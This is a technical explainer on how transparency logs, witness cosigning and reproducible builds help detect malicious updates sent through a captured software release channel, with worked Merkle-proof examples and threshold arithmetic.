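# Transparency logs and reproducible builds as checks on a captured release channel

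## Release channels and how they are captured

Transparency logs and reproducible builds let outsiders check the software that a publisher sends to its users. A transparency log is a public list of releases whose operator can add entries but cannot remove or change them without leaving proof. A reproducible build turns source code, the text that programmers write, into a program in such a way that anyone who repeats the process gets an identical file, bit for bit.

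A release channel is the path by which a publisher's programs and updates reach users' machines. Publishers need it to fix bugs and close security holes, but it can also deliver any other software. In *Protecting Software Updates*, a staff member of the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) called update channels "an unclosable hole that enables installation of arbitrary software", often at the most privileged level of the machine. The usual protection is a digital signature, which the machine checks before it installs anything. This protection fails when the publisher is captured, meaning that its keys, build system, staff or management serve an attacker through theft, infiltration, coercion or choice. A captured publisher's updates still carry a valid signature, so machines that trust the publisher install them.

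### From source code to installed update

Debian, a free operating system based on Linux, has a simple release channel. A maintainer changes the source code of a package, such as a text editor. A compiler and other build tools translate the source into machine code and pack it into an artifact, the exact file that Debian publishes and users install. The maintainer signs the upload with a personal key, and the Debian archive accepts it only if that key is on its list of maintainers' keys.

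The next steps use cryptographic hashes. A hash function takes a file of any size and computes a short string called a hash or digest. The widely used SHA-256 produces a digest of 256 bits. NIST, the US standards institute, calls such functions secure because nobody can feasibly find two files with the same digest, or construct a file to fit a given digest. Changing a single character of the file almost certainly changes the digest. Anyone who knows the right digest can therefore recognise the right file, wherever it came from.

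According to the manual of APT, the program that installs Debian packages, the archive removes the maintainer's signature once it has accepted a package. It records the package's digest in a file named Packages, then records the digests of the Packages files in a file named Release. It signs only the Release file, using the archive's key. Mirrors, which are servers run by many different organisations, copy all of these files. When a user's machine downloads a package from a mirror, APT checks the signature on Release, then checks the Packages file against its digest in Release and the package against its digest in Packages. One signature therefore covers the whole archive, because a change to any package would break this chain of digests.

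A digital signature uses two keys, a private key that the signer keeps secret and a matching public key that the signer gives out (NIST, *Digital Signature Standard (DSS)*, 2023). To sign a file, the signer hashes it and runs the digest and the private key through a signing algorithm. Anyone can then verify the signature by hashing the file again and checking it with the public key. Only the holder of the private key can produce a signature that passes. Debian ships its public keys with the operating system, so a new machine can check updates from its first day.

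Other publishers use a similar design and leave the user less to do. Claude Code, an AI coding agent from Anthropic, checks for updates when it starts and periodically while it runs. It downloads and installs them in the background, and they take effect the next time it starts. By default it follows the "latest" channel, which delivers each release immediately. The "stable" channel runs about a week behind and skips releases with major regressions. Anthropic publishes a manifest for every release that lists the SHA-256 digest of the program for each platform, and signs the manifest with a single key.

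### What a valid signature proves

A valid signature proves that someone with access to the private key signed exactly this file. Cooper, Feldman and Witte (2018) write in *Protecting Software Integrity Through Code Signing* that a signature shows that nobody has modified the code since it was signed, and identifies who controlled the code at that time. Attributing the signature to the publisher depends on the publisher having kept the key secret.

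A signature check does not compare one customer's copy with anyone else's. A publisher can sign two different files, label both as version 4.2 and send one of them to a single customer. Both files pass, and no one can tell from the signature that a second file exists.

A release's signature does not tie the file to its source code. Developers sign the finished file, and the signature contains no record of how it was built. *CHAINIAC* (Nikitin, Kokoris-Kogias and colleagues, 2017), a proposal for a decentralised update system, describes the design that most update systems share: one key pair, a developer who builds the source, and an update centre from which users download the product. The paper points out that if an attacker swaps the built program for a backdoored one before signing, the developers may sign it without noticing.

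A valid signature still doesn't show that the publisher intended the release, because a thief or an employee acting under threat can produce the same kind of signature with the same key. The APT manual states that trusting an archive means trusting its maintainer to guard the archive's integrity, not trusting that its packages are free of malicious code.

Signatures can serve as evidence after an attack. NIST notes that a recipient can use a signature to show a third party that the claimed signer produced it. A victim who kept a malicious update would have good evidence that the publisher's key had signed it, but would need some reason to examine the update.

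### Ways to capture a channel

Attackers can enter at almost any stage, and what they gain depends on the stage. SLSA's *Threats & mitigations*, part of an industry framework for securing the software supply chain, groups threats by where they occur, from the producer and source repository through the build to publication and distribution.

OpenAI came close to having a signing key stolen in 2026. On March 31, attackers compromised Axios, a widely used programming library. An automated job in OpenAI's signing process for macOS apps downloaded and ran the malicious version. The job had access to the certificate that marks ChatGPT Desktop, Codex and other apps as genuine. OpenAI judged in *Our response to the Axios developer tool compromise* (2026) that the malware had probably not taken the certificate, partly because of the order in which the job's steps ran. It replaced the certificate anyway,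 since a thief could have used it to pass off other code as OpenAI's. The company traced the incident to a misconfiguration in the job, which referred to an outside component by a movable label instead of a fixed version and set no minimum age for new packages.

A thief who has stolen a signing key still needs a way to get a file onto users' machines, such as a fake download page or a hijacked connection. *Contours for binary transparency*, a talk on logging software releases, recounts that the Flame malware of 2012 had both a rogue Microsoft signing certificate and a delivery route through Windows Update.

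An attacker who controls the build server doesn't need the signing key, because the publisher will unknowingly sign the tampered artifact. *Reproducible Builds* (Lamb and Zacchiroli, 2021) gives the example of a Linux distribution that compiles safe source code on compromised servers and unwittingly spreads malicious programs. The SolarWinds attack of 2020 tampered with software at build time. SLSA describes one way to do this on a build machine that runs successive jobs without a clean restart. The attacker's job replaces `make`, the program that directs compilation, with a malicious version. The next job is legitimate and uses the official source, but it runs the malicious `make`, which can insert code that isn't in that source.

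An attacker who captures a delivery server gains much less if the signing key is kept elsewhere. A mirror that alters a Debian package breaks the chain of digests, and APT's designers meant the chain to guard against this attack and against interception on the network. The mirror can still withhold updates. Nikitin and colleagues list replay and freeze attacks, which keep a victim from learning of new updates and so leave known security holes open. The risk is greater when one server both signs and delivers packages. The APT manual states that APT's checks do not defend against a compromise of the master server, which signs the packages, or of the key that signs the Release file.

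Malicious insiders already have the access that outsiders must steal. In one of SLSA's examples, an administrator turns off the rule that protects a repository's main branch, pushes a change and turns the rule back on. In another, an employee of the company that hosts the source code sends altered source to one particular build system and the normal source to everyone else. Two trusted colleagues can also agree to write and approve a bad change, a threat that SLSA lists but does not currently address. An outsider may also become an insider, as the person behind the 2024 backdoor in the xz compression tool did by earning a maintainer's rights.

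Honest developers can also be coerced into compromising a release channel. Nikitin and colleagues observe that when several developers share a key, an attacker has to coerce only one of them. The state can apply pressure through the courts, as the FBI did in 2016 when it sought modified software from Apple to unlock an iPhone. The ACLU's *How Malicious Software Updates Endanger Everyone*, a guide for developers, describes a hypothetical case in which the FBI orders a release manager, under a gag order, to send a keystroke logger to one suspect through the automatic update network. The ACLU argued that US law does not clearly oblige developers to subvert an update channel in this way, and said it was unclear whether any government had sought such an order.

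Secret orders to large publishers exist, at least for related purposes. On November 19, 2026, a British tribunal confirmed that the government had given Apple a "technical capability notice" directed at the encryption of iCloud accounts (Martin 2026, *UK court confirms British government served Apple with secret encryption notice*). The government had refused to acknowledge the notice for almost two years, although the press had widely reported it. According to the judgment (Carmichael, Chamberlain and Johnson 2026), the government had at first wanted to keep even the existence of Apple's legal challenge secret. The notice reportedly required Apple to retain the ability to read stored data, not to ship a malicious update, so the case is better evidence that such orders are kept secret than that they are used against release channels.

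The last possibility is that a publisher attacks its own users. SLSA says its controls cannot directly mitigate this. Users need another reason to trust the publisher, such as an active community that reads the source, or a company with enough to lose from lawsuits or a damaged reputation. SLSA calls the decision whether to trust a publisher "a judgement call with no straightforward answer."

### Targeted and general updates

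Whoever controls a release channel can send a malicious update to everyone or only to chosen victims. Sending it to everyone reaches the most machines, but also the most people who could analyze it. If only the victims receive it, researchers who examine their own copies see the normal version and find nothing wrong. A targeted update is the natural choice for surveillance of particular people.

The distinction concerns who receives the code, and an update sent to everyone can still be used against only a few people. In one of the ACLU's scenarios, the maker of a photo-sharing app is ordered to send all its users the same patch, which lets the police later turn on location tracking for any one of them.

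To target one user, an attacker must know which machine is requesting the update. The ACLU therefore recommends that publishers let users download updates anonymously and from many mirrors, so that an attacker can neither predict where a victim will download nor recognise the victim there. It criticised Apple because an iPhone accepts an update only with a signature made for that individual device, which makes it easier to deliver a version made for one person. Delaying updates helps only against bad releases sent to everyone. A user who installs updates a week late avoids such a release if somebody discovers it within the week, but a version made for that user alone reaches nobody else who could discover it.

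### Three questions about an update

A user who wants more assurance than a signature gives has three things to ask:

1. Did everyone get the same artifact?
2. Does the artifact match its source?
3. Is the source itself honest?

Transparency logs address whether everyone got the same artifact. If machines refuse any update missing from a public log, an attacker who wants to serve a special version to one person has to enter it where others can see it. *Contours for binary transparency* distinguishes this from the problem that reproducible builds solve, which is whether a program came from particular source code. A log doesn't help with that problem, because a release tampered with on the build server would appear in it like any other.

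Reproducible builds make it possible to check whether a released file matches its source. Lamb and Zacchiroli call a build reproducible if, given the same versions of the source and all build dependencies, it always produces bit-for-bit identical artifacts, whatever the environment. Independent parties can then rebuild a release and compare its digest with that of the published file. A match verifies only the file they compared. The victim of a targeted update has a different file, so a successful rebuild tells them nothing about it unless their own machine also makes the comparison. Transparency logs can help expose such targeted files, but they don't show whether a file matches its source.

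Neither transparency logs nor reproducible builds can establish that the source is free of malicious code. SLSA's *Supply chain threats* defines source integrity as source code that represents the intent of its producer, so malicious code meets the definition if the producer intended it. Lamb and Zacchiroli write that trust in the source comes from auditing it or, more likely, from trusting its developers. If the published source contains a backdoor that no reviewer has caught, every independent rebuild will reproduce it, and the log will show that everyone received the same release.

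## What a transparency log can prove

A transparency log lets people detect when a release has been deleted from a publisher's list. If the list were just a web page, whoever captured the publisher could delete a line, and no visitor could prove it had been there. The log stores its entries in a Merkle tree, which condenses any number of entries into a single hash. Anyone who keeps that hash can later tell whether an entry has changed. Stopping the log's operator from showing different lists to different visitors is harder and requires help from outside the log.

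### A tree of eight entries

Suppose a log holds eight entries, each recording the digest of one release. Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, in *RFC 9162*, specify how to hash such a list. They wrote the rules for Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs for the certificates that identify websites, but the method works for any data. The operator first hashes each entry with a zero byte in front of it. Writing A for the result of the first entry, and ‖ for joining two strings:

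`A = hash(0x00 ‖ entry 1)`

The operator then hashes these results in pairs, this time with a byte of value one in front:

`AB = hash(0x01 ‖ A ‖ B)`

It pairs up the new hashes in the same way until only one, the root, remains.

```
                  root
              /          \
         ABCD              EFGH
        /    \            /    \
      AB      CD        EF      GH
     /  \    /  \      /  \    /  \
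    A    B  C    D    E    F  G    H
    1    2  3    4    5    6  7    8
```

The different first bytes distinguish entries from pairs. Without them, an attacker could present the joined hashes A and B as an entry, and that false entry would hash to AB.

Changing entry 3 changes its hash, C, and therefore the combined hashes CD and ABCD, and the root. The operator signs the root together with the number of entries to produce a checkpoint. One checkpoint fixes the content and order of the whole log.

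An inclusion proof shows that an entry is in the log that a checkpoint describes. To prove that entry 6 is there, the operator sends three hashes: E, GH and ABCD. The user's machine computes F from its own copy of the entry and works upwards:

```
EF   = hash(0x01 ‖ E ‖ F)
EFGH = hash(0x01 ‖ EF ‖ GH)
root = hash(0x01 ‖ ABCD ‖ EFGH)
```

If the result equals the root in the checkpoint, entry 6 is in the log. To forge the proof, an attacker would have to find two inputs with the same hash, which nobody can feasibly do with SHA-256. The machine can check the proof without the other seven entries.

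A consistency proof shows that a later log contains all of an earlier one, unchanged. Suppose the machine saved a checkpoint when the log had six entries. The root was then `hash(0x01 ‖ ABCD ‖ EF)`, because the rules split six entries into a group of four and a group of two. To prove that the log of eight entries extends the log of six, the operator sends EF, GH and ABCD. The machine recomputes two roots:

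```
old root = hash(0x01 ‖ ABCD ‖ EF)
new root = hash(0x01 ‖ ABCD ‖ hash(0x01 ‖ EF ‖ GH))
```

If both recomputed roots match the signed checkpoints, the first six entries are the same in both logs. If the operator had altered entry 3 between checkpoints, the new tree would contain a different hash ABCD, and no single value for ABCD could produce both roots.

Inclusion and consistency proofs both stay short as the log grows, because doubling the number of entries adds only one level to the tree. A log of a billion entries has about 30 levels, so an inclusion proof contains about 30 hashes, or 960 bytes at 32 bytes per hash. A consistency proof contains at most one more hash.

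### Serving the tree as tiles

A log can be expensive to run even if its proofs are short. The first generation of certificate logs kept their entries in a database and computed each proof on request. *End of Life Plan for RFC 6962 Certificate Transparency Logs* (Aas, 2025) reports that Let's Encrypt, which issues certificates and runs logs, was paying cloud bills "approaching seven figures" a year to run logs this way. Each of its databases held between 7 and 10 terabytes. Readers sometimes overloaded a log by trying to download all of it, and limits on their download rate slowed the discovery of bad certificates.

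Newer logs publish the tree as tiles, plain files that each hold a fixed block of it. In Let's Encrypt's design, a full tile has 256 hashes from one level of the tree, or 256 entries. The reader works out which tiles contain the hashes for a proof, downloads them and assembles the proof itself. transparency.dev's *Tile-Based Transparency Logs* points out that tiling leaves the hashing and the proofs unchanged.

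The saving comes mostly from caching. An entry has a different inclusion proof for every size of the log, so Cox (2019) calculates in *Transparent Logs for Skeptical Clients* that a log with N entries can receive requests for about N²/2 different proofs. The tree has only about 2N permanent hashes, and a full tile never changes, so an ordinary web cache can store and reuse it. Tiles make the download larger. For a log of 100 million entries, Cox puts a typical proof at about 24 kilobytes of tiles, compared with less than one kilobyte for the bare hashes, but a client can keep the upper-level tiles for its next proof. The operator also needs to store only the bottom row of hashes in each tile, which cuts hash storage by nearly half.

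Whoever runs a cache of the log can't alter its data undetected if clients verify what they download. Go's *tlog* (2026), the code behind a log for software written in Go, hashes downloaded tiles of log data and compares the result with the log's root hash before relying on them.

Let's Encrypt ran three tiled logs for a year as a trial, and *Reflections on a Year of Sunlight* (McPherrin, 2025) reports that a single server comfortably handled the writing for each. Valsorda, who designed the tiled format, runs a log through his own firm for about $10,000 a year, including hardware, hosting and bandwidth. In *You Should Run a Certificate Transparency Log*, he estimates that tiles reduce bandwidth by almost 80%. His bill is not directly comparable with Let's Encrypt's, which covered several logs, and McPherrin warned that Let's Encrypt's tiled logs might cost more than $10,000 each. Even so,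 the tiled format makes running a log affordable for a small organisation.

Tiled certificate logs also add each entry before responding to the submission. Older logs could respond immediately with a signed promise to add the entry later, usually within 24 hours, and several important logs missed that deadline. If a machine accepted such a promise for a software update, it could install a malicious file a day before anyone could find it in the log.

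### From publisher to monitor

In a logged release channel, the publisher builds the artifact, signs its digest and submits both the digest and the signature to the log. The log operator, who may also be the publisher, adds the entry and issues a new checkpoint. The client, the program that installs updates on the user's machine, receives the artifact with an inclusion proof and a checkpoint. It checks the publisher's signature, the inclusion proof, and a consistency proof between the last checkpoint it saved and the new one.

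A monitor downloads all the log entries and looks for releases that should not be there. It has no record of what any particular client has installed, and the client does not read the log. The design depends on the monitor and the client relying on the same log. Independent parties called witnesses countersign the log's checkpoints to ensure this.

The talk outline *System Transparency Logging* assumes an attacker who controls the publisher's signing keys and release servers, the log itself, and a limited number of the witnesses. According to the outline, even this attacker must publish evidence of a malicious artifact before a client will install it, provided the client refuses any artifact missing from the log that monitors read. Publication does not block the attack, so it can prevent one only by deterring an attacker who fears exposure.

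A log entry may provide little evidence about the file it records. Artifacts can run to gigabytes, so a log usually stores only their digests. A monitor that finds an unfamiliar digest knows that somebody used the publisher's key to sign a file, but can't examine the file without a copy. *Contour* (Al-Bassam and Meiklejohn, 2017), a design for logging software packages, gives the example of a machine that receives updates 1 and 3 of a package while the log lists updates 1, 2 and 3. Update 2 may have gone only to a chosen victim. The machine's owner can ask the publisher for update 2, and a publisher that can't produce it needs to explain why.

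The guarantee also depends on the program that makes the checks, which gets its own updates through some release channel. Malicious software that controls a machine can switch the checks off. An attacker who gains control through a malicious update must log that first update, but could then send more to the same machine without logging them.

### One log, two histories

The proofs described so far do not guarantee that the client and the monitor see the same log. In a split view, the operator maintains two versions and shows one of them only to the victim.

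Suppose the operator of the eight-entry log is working with a captured publisher, and everyone has already seen the first six entries. For the public, the operator adds two ordinary releases as entries 7 and 8. For the victim, it replaces entry 7 with the digest of a malicious update. This changes the hash G to G*, which changes GH to G*H and therefore the root. The operator signs a checkpoint for each version, and both checkpoints state a size of eight.

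The victim's client requests proof that the malicious update is in the log. It receives H, EF and ABCD, which combine with G* to give the root in its checkpoint. It then requests proof that this log extends the version it last checked, and receives EF, G*H and ABCD. ABCD and EF give the old root, because the first six entries are the same in both versions. All three hashes together give the victim's new root, because the operator used G*H to compute it. Both checks pass, so the client installs the update.

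Meanwhile the monitor receives EF, GH and ABCD for the public version. Its checks pass too, and it reads eight harmless entries.

Each consistency proof compares two checkpoints that the same party has seen. Both versions extend the six-entry log, so no check fails unless someone compares the victim's checkpoint with the monitor's. Laurie and colleagues acknowledge that a log can defeat their auditing methods this way. They conclude that users must treat each log as a trusted third party until other mechanisms fix this weakness.

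A split view is awkward to maintain because the victim's client has saved the false root and will reject any later checkpoint that does not extend it. The operator must therefore serve the victim a separate log forever. Cox notes that the operator could be exposed if it made one mistake about whom to deceive, or if the victim ever connected through a proxy. Two signed checkpoints with the same size and different roots would then prove that the operator, or someone with its key, had lied. But this assumes that the client keeps its saved checkpoint. A malicious update that controls the machine could overwrite it and return the client to the public log.

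### Gossip and how to block it

One remedy is gossip, in which clients exchange checkpoints with monitors and with each other. If two checkpoints record different log sizes, whoever compares them asks the operator for a consistency proof, which the operator cannot supply if it has split the log.

Gossip exposes a split view only after the client has accepted the entry. Al-Bassam and Meiklejohn argue that this makes it a poor fit for software, because an attacker who has deceived the client can then stop it from gossiping. An attacker who controls the victim's network connection can drop the gossip messages, and a malicious update that has already run can disable the gossip program. The attacker may not need to block messages for long. One gossip protocol proposed for certificate logs held items in a fixed-size pool and eventually discarded them, so an attacker would have had to block messages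 only until the incriminating checkpoint was discarded.

Despite this objection, gossip can still catch an operator that deceives many people, since only some of them need a working connection. It gives the least protection to a single victim on a hostile network, who is also the most likely target of a split view.

### Witnesses and thresholds

Witnesses let the client check for a split view before it installs anything. *Keeping Authorities "Honest or Bust" with Decentralized Witness Cosigning* (Syta, Tamas and colleagues, 2015) proposes that a large and diverse group jointly sign the statements of certificate issuers, update services and similar authorities. In a logged channel, witnesses sign checkpoints. The publisher can send the witnesses' signatures with the artifact, and the client can verify them offline, so cutting the client's connection doesn't help an attacker.

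The *Transparency Log Witness Protocol*, a specification for this exchange, sets out what a witness must do:

1. The log sends its new checkpoint, the size of the last checkpoint that the witness signed, and a consistency proof between the two.
2. The witness verifies the log's signature, compares the stated size with its own record and verifies the proof. If the two sizes are equal, the roots must be equal too.
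3. The witness saves the new checkpoint and returns a signature with a timestamp.

The witness must compare a new checkpoint with the last one it saved and save the new one in a single indivisible step. Otherwise, two simultaneous requests could lead it to sign a checkpoint for a larger log and then one for a smaller log. One witness can serve many logs because it stores only the latest checkpoint of each and does not read the entries.

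A witness that has signed the public version of the eight-entry log will refuse to sign the victim's version, which has the same size but a different root. But a witness that receives the victim's version first will sign it, because it also extends the six-entry log. Because a witness can follow its rules and still help the attacker, clients require signatures from several witnesses, at least k from a list of n.

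If a checkpoint needs signatures from three of five witnesses, an attacker who controls the log must get three on the victim's version and three on the public one. Five honest witnesses can't provide all six, because each signs only one version. One corrupt witness makes the attack possible by signing both. The attacker shows the public version to two honest witnesses, deceives the other two into signing the victim's version, and gets the third signature on each from the corrupt witness.

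Niels Möller worked out the general case on the mailing list of Sigsum, a project that builds logs for signed checksums. If each checkpoint needs k witness signatures, two conflicting checkpoints need 2k. An honest witness signs at most one of them and a corrupt witness can sign both, so n witnesses, c of them corrupt, can give up to n + c signatures. The attack therefore works when c is at least 2k − n. Raising k makes the attack harder, but fewer witnesses can then fail before updates stop.

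| Rule | Witnesses that can be offline | Corrupt witnesses needed for a split view |
|---|---|---|
| 2 of 3 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 of 5 | 2 | 1 |
| 4 of 5 | 1 | 3 |
| 5 of 8 | 3 | 2 |
| 6 of 8 | 2 | 4 |
| 8 of 15 | 7 | 1 |
| 11 of 15 | 4 | 7 |

Möller recommends requiring signatures from more than two thirds of the witnesses, which means 4 of 5. The rule then still works if the number of dishonest witnesses is no more than the total minus the required k (one, when 4 of 5 must sign), whether they refuse to sign or sign both versions.

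A simple majority is a weak rule by this measure, but people may still choose it for good reasons. When a colleague suggested 8 of 15 in January 2025, Möller pointed out that one compromised witness and a compromised log would be enough to defeat it, but he agreed to it as a starting point. The witnesses were all devices of one kind, and he thought the easiest way to attack them might be through their software updates. An attacker who captured that release channel could take over all fifteen as easily as one. The arithmetic holds only if the witnesses are independent, and witnesses that share a supplier, operator or government could be compromised together.

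The count also assumes that the client and the monitor rely on the same witnesses. Möller noted that if their lists have no witness in common, the log can show each group a completely different tree and nobody will notice. He suggested that a log should have to commit to a checkpoint before it can identify the witness asking for it, so that it could not tailor the version to that witness. In the current protocol, the log contacts the witnesses itself and can therefore identify each one.

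Monitors must also check witness signatures. Debian's manual page for `sigsum-monitor`, Sigsum's tool for reading logs, warns that the program is unfinished, doesn't verify witness signatures and keeps no state between runs. An attacker who runs the log can deceive such a monitor without a corrupt witness, by showing the malicious entry to every client and witness and giving the monitor a clean copy of the log that no witness has signed.

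Sigsum has since made it easier for everyone to use the same list. Glasklar Teknik's *Named policies for Sigsum* describes ready-made sets of logs, witnesses and thresholds that publishers, clients and monitors can select by name. One example policy requires two of three witnesses, so one corrupt witness would be enough to let the log show different versions to different users.

An attacker can also deceive a monitor without splitting the log. Sigsum (2021) describes an attacker who controls the servers that a monitor contacts and keeps returning an old checkpoint. For example, witnesses may have signed six checkpoints in succession, and the victim may have installed an artifact that first appears in the fifth, while the monitor has received only the first three. Everything the monitor receives is genuine, and the log appears to have no new entries.

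Timestamps help against this, because a witness that has signed a larger log will not sign the smaller one again. A monitor can treat an old timestamp as a warning. The *Transparency Log Witness Protocol* still lists the separation of clients from monitors as an unsolved problem, and suggests that monitors may need more signatures than clients. If clients accept three of five witnesses and monitors require all five, an attacker needs three corrupt witnesses to create a split view, instead of the one needed when both accept three. A witness that goes offline would then hold up the monitors, but users would still get their updates.

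Public witnessing is at an early stage. According to transparency.dev, Google's TrustFabric team, which develops log software, was running a test witness in 2026 and still preparing one for production.

### Committing to a blockchain

Somebody has to choose the witnesses and make sure that one party does not run several of them under different names. Al-Bassam and Meiklejohn saw this coordination as an obstacle to deployment, and designed Contour to do without it. Contour uses Bitcoin's blockchain, a public ledger that thousands of computers copy. Miners add a block of transactions roughly every ten minutes. Each block contains the hash of the one before and takes a large amount of computation to add, so changing an old block would mean repeating that work for it and every block after it.

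A publisher using Contour collects the digests of a batch of packages in a Merkle tree. It places the tree's 32-byte root in a Bitcoin transaction from an address that clients know. With each package it sends an inclusion proof that the package is in the batch and another that the transaction is in a block. The client stores a hash for every block and checks both proofs against these hashes. Monitors read every transaction from the publisher's address. As long as everyone follows the same blockchain, the publisher cannot show a batch to a client and hide its root from the monitors.

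Al-Bassam and Meiklejohn tested the design on Debian's archive of about 980,000 packages. Each transaction cost $4.21 in fees in December 2017, or $16.84 a day for Debian's four daily archive updates. The proofs added about 1.3 kilobytes to each package, or 0.1% of an average download. A monitor needed 145 gigabytes of disk space for a full copy of the blockchain.

An attacker can split the log only by splitting the blockchain. Against a client with a normal connection, this would take more computing power than all honest miners had together, and the paper put the cost at about $2 billion. An attacker who controls the client's network can do it for much less, by withholding new blocks from the client and slowly mining false ones. If the client waits for six blocks and the attacker has a week, the estimate falls to $8.3 million. The false blocks would then arrive more than a day apart, which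 a client could treat as a warning sign. If the client rejected gaps longer than three hours, the cost would rise to $91.8 million.

Nearly all of the $8.3 million would pay for mining machines, which the attacker could keep or sell. The electricity for six false blocks would cost $95,448, and the attacker would forgo $871,500 in mining rewards. A government or mining company that already had the machines could have attacked a single client for about a million dollars. These figures date from December 2017 and change with the price of Bitcoin. The $4.21 fee, for example, had been 28 cents at the start of that year.

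Contour relies on making the attack expensive rather than on trusting named witnesses, which is useful where nobody can agree on which witnesses to trust. But a client that waits for six blocks gets an urgent security fix about an hour late, while witnesses can sign a checkpoint as soon as the log issues it.

The blockchain holds only roots, so a publisher could commit to a package and never let monitors see the file. A publisher could do the same with any log that stores digests without files. Al-Bassam and Meiklejohn propose that archive servers copy everything the publisher releases and that clients wait until an archive has the relevant batch. For Debian, such an archive would start at 1.7 terabytes and grow by 11 gigabytes a day.

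### Harmful entries and missing readers

A log accepts harmful and harmless artifacts alike, so somebody has to inspect them. Contour's monitors are supposed to check packages for malware, but its design doesn't specify how.

How easily a monitor can recognise a bad entry depends on how the attacker captured the channel. If a thief has stolen the signing key, the publisher can compare the log with its own records and find a release it did not make. If the attacker controls the publisher, that comparison is useless. An outsider then sees only an entry with a valid signature and needs another reason to suspect it, such as a version the publisher never offered for download or a digest that nobody can reproduce from the source.

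An inclusion proof is just as valid when nobody reads the log. Certificate logs get plenty of traffic, but that is poor evidence that anyone checks them. Valsorda (2025), in *The names tiles Static CT API extension*, reviewed two new programs for reading certificate logs. Neither verified the operator's signature or checked that the entries belonged to the signed root, so both would accept any list of entries the operator sent. He guessed that a large part of the reading, perhaps most, came from similar programs that only collect domain names.

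## What rebuilding from source can prove

Independent rebuilders build a release from source and compare the result with the published artifact, so they can catch code that was added on the build server. The comparison is useful only if untampered builds of the same source always match, and ordinary builds often differ.

### Why honest builds differ

Reproducible Builds is a non-profit project that grew out of Debian. Under its *Definitions*, the publisher specifies which files must match and which properties of the environment matter, such as compiler and library versions. A short list of required properties makes the build easier for a stranger to repeat.

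Timestamps cause the most reproducibility failures, according to Lamb and Zacchiroli. A C programmer can write `__DATE__` in the source, and the compiler will replace it with the current date, so Tuesday's build differs from Monday's. Similarly, `__FILE__` can insert the source file's location, which depends on where the builder unpacked it. An operating system may list the files in a folder in any order, and the build of the PikePDF library used to join its source files in whatever order the system listed them. Other differences come from archives that record their owner's name, parallel tasks that finish in a different order, and unused gaps in a file that contain leftover data from memory.

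Different build tools can also produce different output. If the instructions require a C compiler but don't specify the version, two rebuilders can use different compilers and get different machine code, even though both compilers work correctly.

Reproducible Builds (2015) specified a setting for dates, `SOURCE_DATE_EPOCH`, which build tools read instead of the clock. It holds a time in seconds since the start of 1970, usually the time of the last change to the source. Debian can take it from the latest entry in a package's changelog. Where an artifact contains many timestamps, tools replace any later than this value and keep the earlier ones, which came from the source. If the source last changed in March 2024, the artifact is dated March 2024, no matter when someone builds it.

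Sorting the list of files makes their order consistent, but paths were harder to standardize. Reproducible Builds recounts that Debian's developers first tried a compiler option that replaces the real folder name with a standard one. The compiler also recorded its own options in the debugging data, so the real name still appeared there until the developers turned that record off. Bitcoin and Tor instead ran their builds in a sealed environment that looked the same on every machine. Lamb and Zacchiroli prefer to fix the causes of the differences, because sealed environments slow down builds and most can't remove randomness.

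A rebuilder also needs to know what the original builder used. Debian records this in a `.buildinfo` file for each build. Debian's *deb-buildinfo(5)* specifies that the file lists the digests of the build's files, the exact version of every installed package that might affect the result, and the relevant environment variables. The rebuilder installs the same versions, repeats the build and compares digests. A participant in Reproducible Builds' *Review of Debian .buildinfo file* suggested adding digests for the installed packages, since two builds of one version could differ, but the format still lists only their names and versions.

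Debian tests for remaining problems by building each package twice, with more than 30 deliberate differences between the builds. For example, the second machine's clock runs 18 months ahead, and its files appear in reverse order. This test compares the two builds with each other, while a separate service, reproduce.debian.net, uses the `.buildinfo` files to rebuild the packages that Debian distributes (Linuxiac's *Debian Now Blocks Non-Reproducible Packages from Testing*). In May 2026, Debian began to keep new packages that fail to reproduce out of its next version, though it allows exceptions (Gevers 2026, *bits from the release team*).

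When two builds differ, their digests don't show why. The program diffoscope unpacks both artifacts, including nested archives, converts their contents into readable text and shows where they differ. Lamb and Zacchiroli describe how diffoscope found a different secret key in each build of a package called GBrowse. The key was generated during the build, so everyone who installed Debian's copy received the same key. The developers fixed this by generating the key during installation instead.

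### What a mismatch proves

Suppose an attacker has planted a malicious `make` on the publisher's build server, as in SLSA's example. A rebuilder who runs the same source through a clean copy of `make` gets a different digest, without needing to know about the attack or recognise the malicious code. An investigator can then use diffoscope to find a piece of the program that has no counterpart in the source.

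To avoid a mismatch, the attacker would have to corrupt every rebuilder in the same way. One honest rebuilder is therefore enough to raise an alarm, but a mismatch can also occur when the release is sound. The build may not be reproducible, the rebuilder may have made a mistake, or the rebuilder's own machine may be compromised.

How strongly a mismatch suggests tampering depends on the package's history. Cascadian (2026), in *Beyond Trusting Open Source Software*, reported that Debian has about 37,000 source packages and that 96% of them are reproducible. Mismatches are normal for the other 1,500 or so, which makes those packages better targets for an attacker. If a package has matched at every release for years, a mismatch deserves immediate investigation.

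Lamb and Zacchiroli suggest that when rebuilders disagree, users could trust the digest that more than half of them report, but they leave open how to organise such a vote in practice. A three-of-five rule is harder to defeat with rebuilders than with witnesses, where one corrupt member can be enough. An honest rebuilder with clean tools will never confirm a tampered artifact, so an attacker needs three corrupt rebuilders. Requiring all five to agree would make a false confirmation even harder, but any one rebuilder could then block every update.

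Hoese (2020) announced Trustix, a tool that leaves this choice to the user. It was designed first for Nix, a system for building and installing software. Each builder keeps a Merkle-tree log of which inputs produced which outputs, and the user's machine compares the logs under a rule the user has set. If an output fails the rule, Trustix hides it and Nix builds the program from source instead. The method doesn't work for programs whose output changes with every build, because the builders' logs would never match.

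An automatic installer can rely on a vote among rebuilders, but anyone investigating a mismatch can repeat the build on another machine and inspect both artifacts. What they find can show that a lone rebuilder was right and the majority wrong.

### A compiler that corrupts its own successors

All of this assumes that at least one rebuilder has clean tools. In *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, Ken Thompson (1984) described an attack that would leave every rebuilder with compromised tools. He attacked the C compiler, which is itself written in C, so each new version must be built with an older one.

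The attack had three steps:

1. Thompson changed the compiler's source so that, whenever it compiled the Unix `login` program, it added a second password that he knew. Anyone who read the compiler's source would have noticed this change.
2. He added another change, which took effect when the compiler compiled its own source. It inserted both changes into the new compiler.
3. He compiled this source once, installed the result as the official compiler, and removed both changes from the source.

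The source code of the compiler and `login` was now clean. But whenever someone used the installed compiler to build a new one, the new compiler contained both changes, and every `login` program it built accepted Thompson's password.

Rebuilding `login` would not expose the backdoor. If the publisher's `.buildinfo` file lists the corrupted compiler, every rebuilder installs it and produces an identical backdoored file, no matter how many rebuilders there are. Thompson concluded that no amount of checking source code protects a user from untrusted code, and that he could have hidden the attack in any program that handles other programs, or even in hardware microcode.

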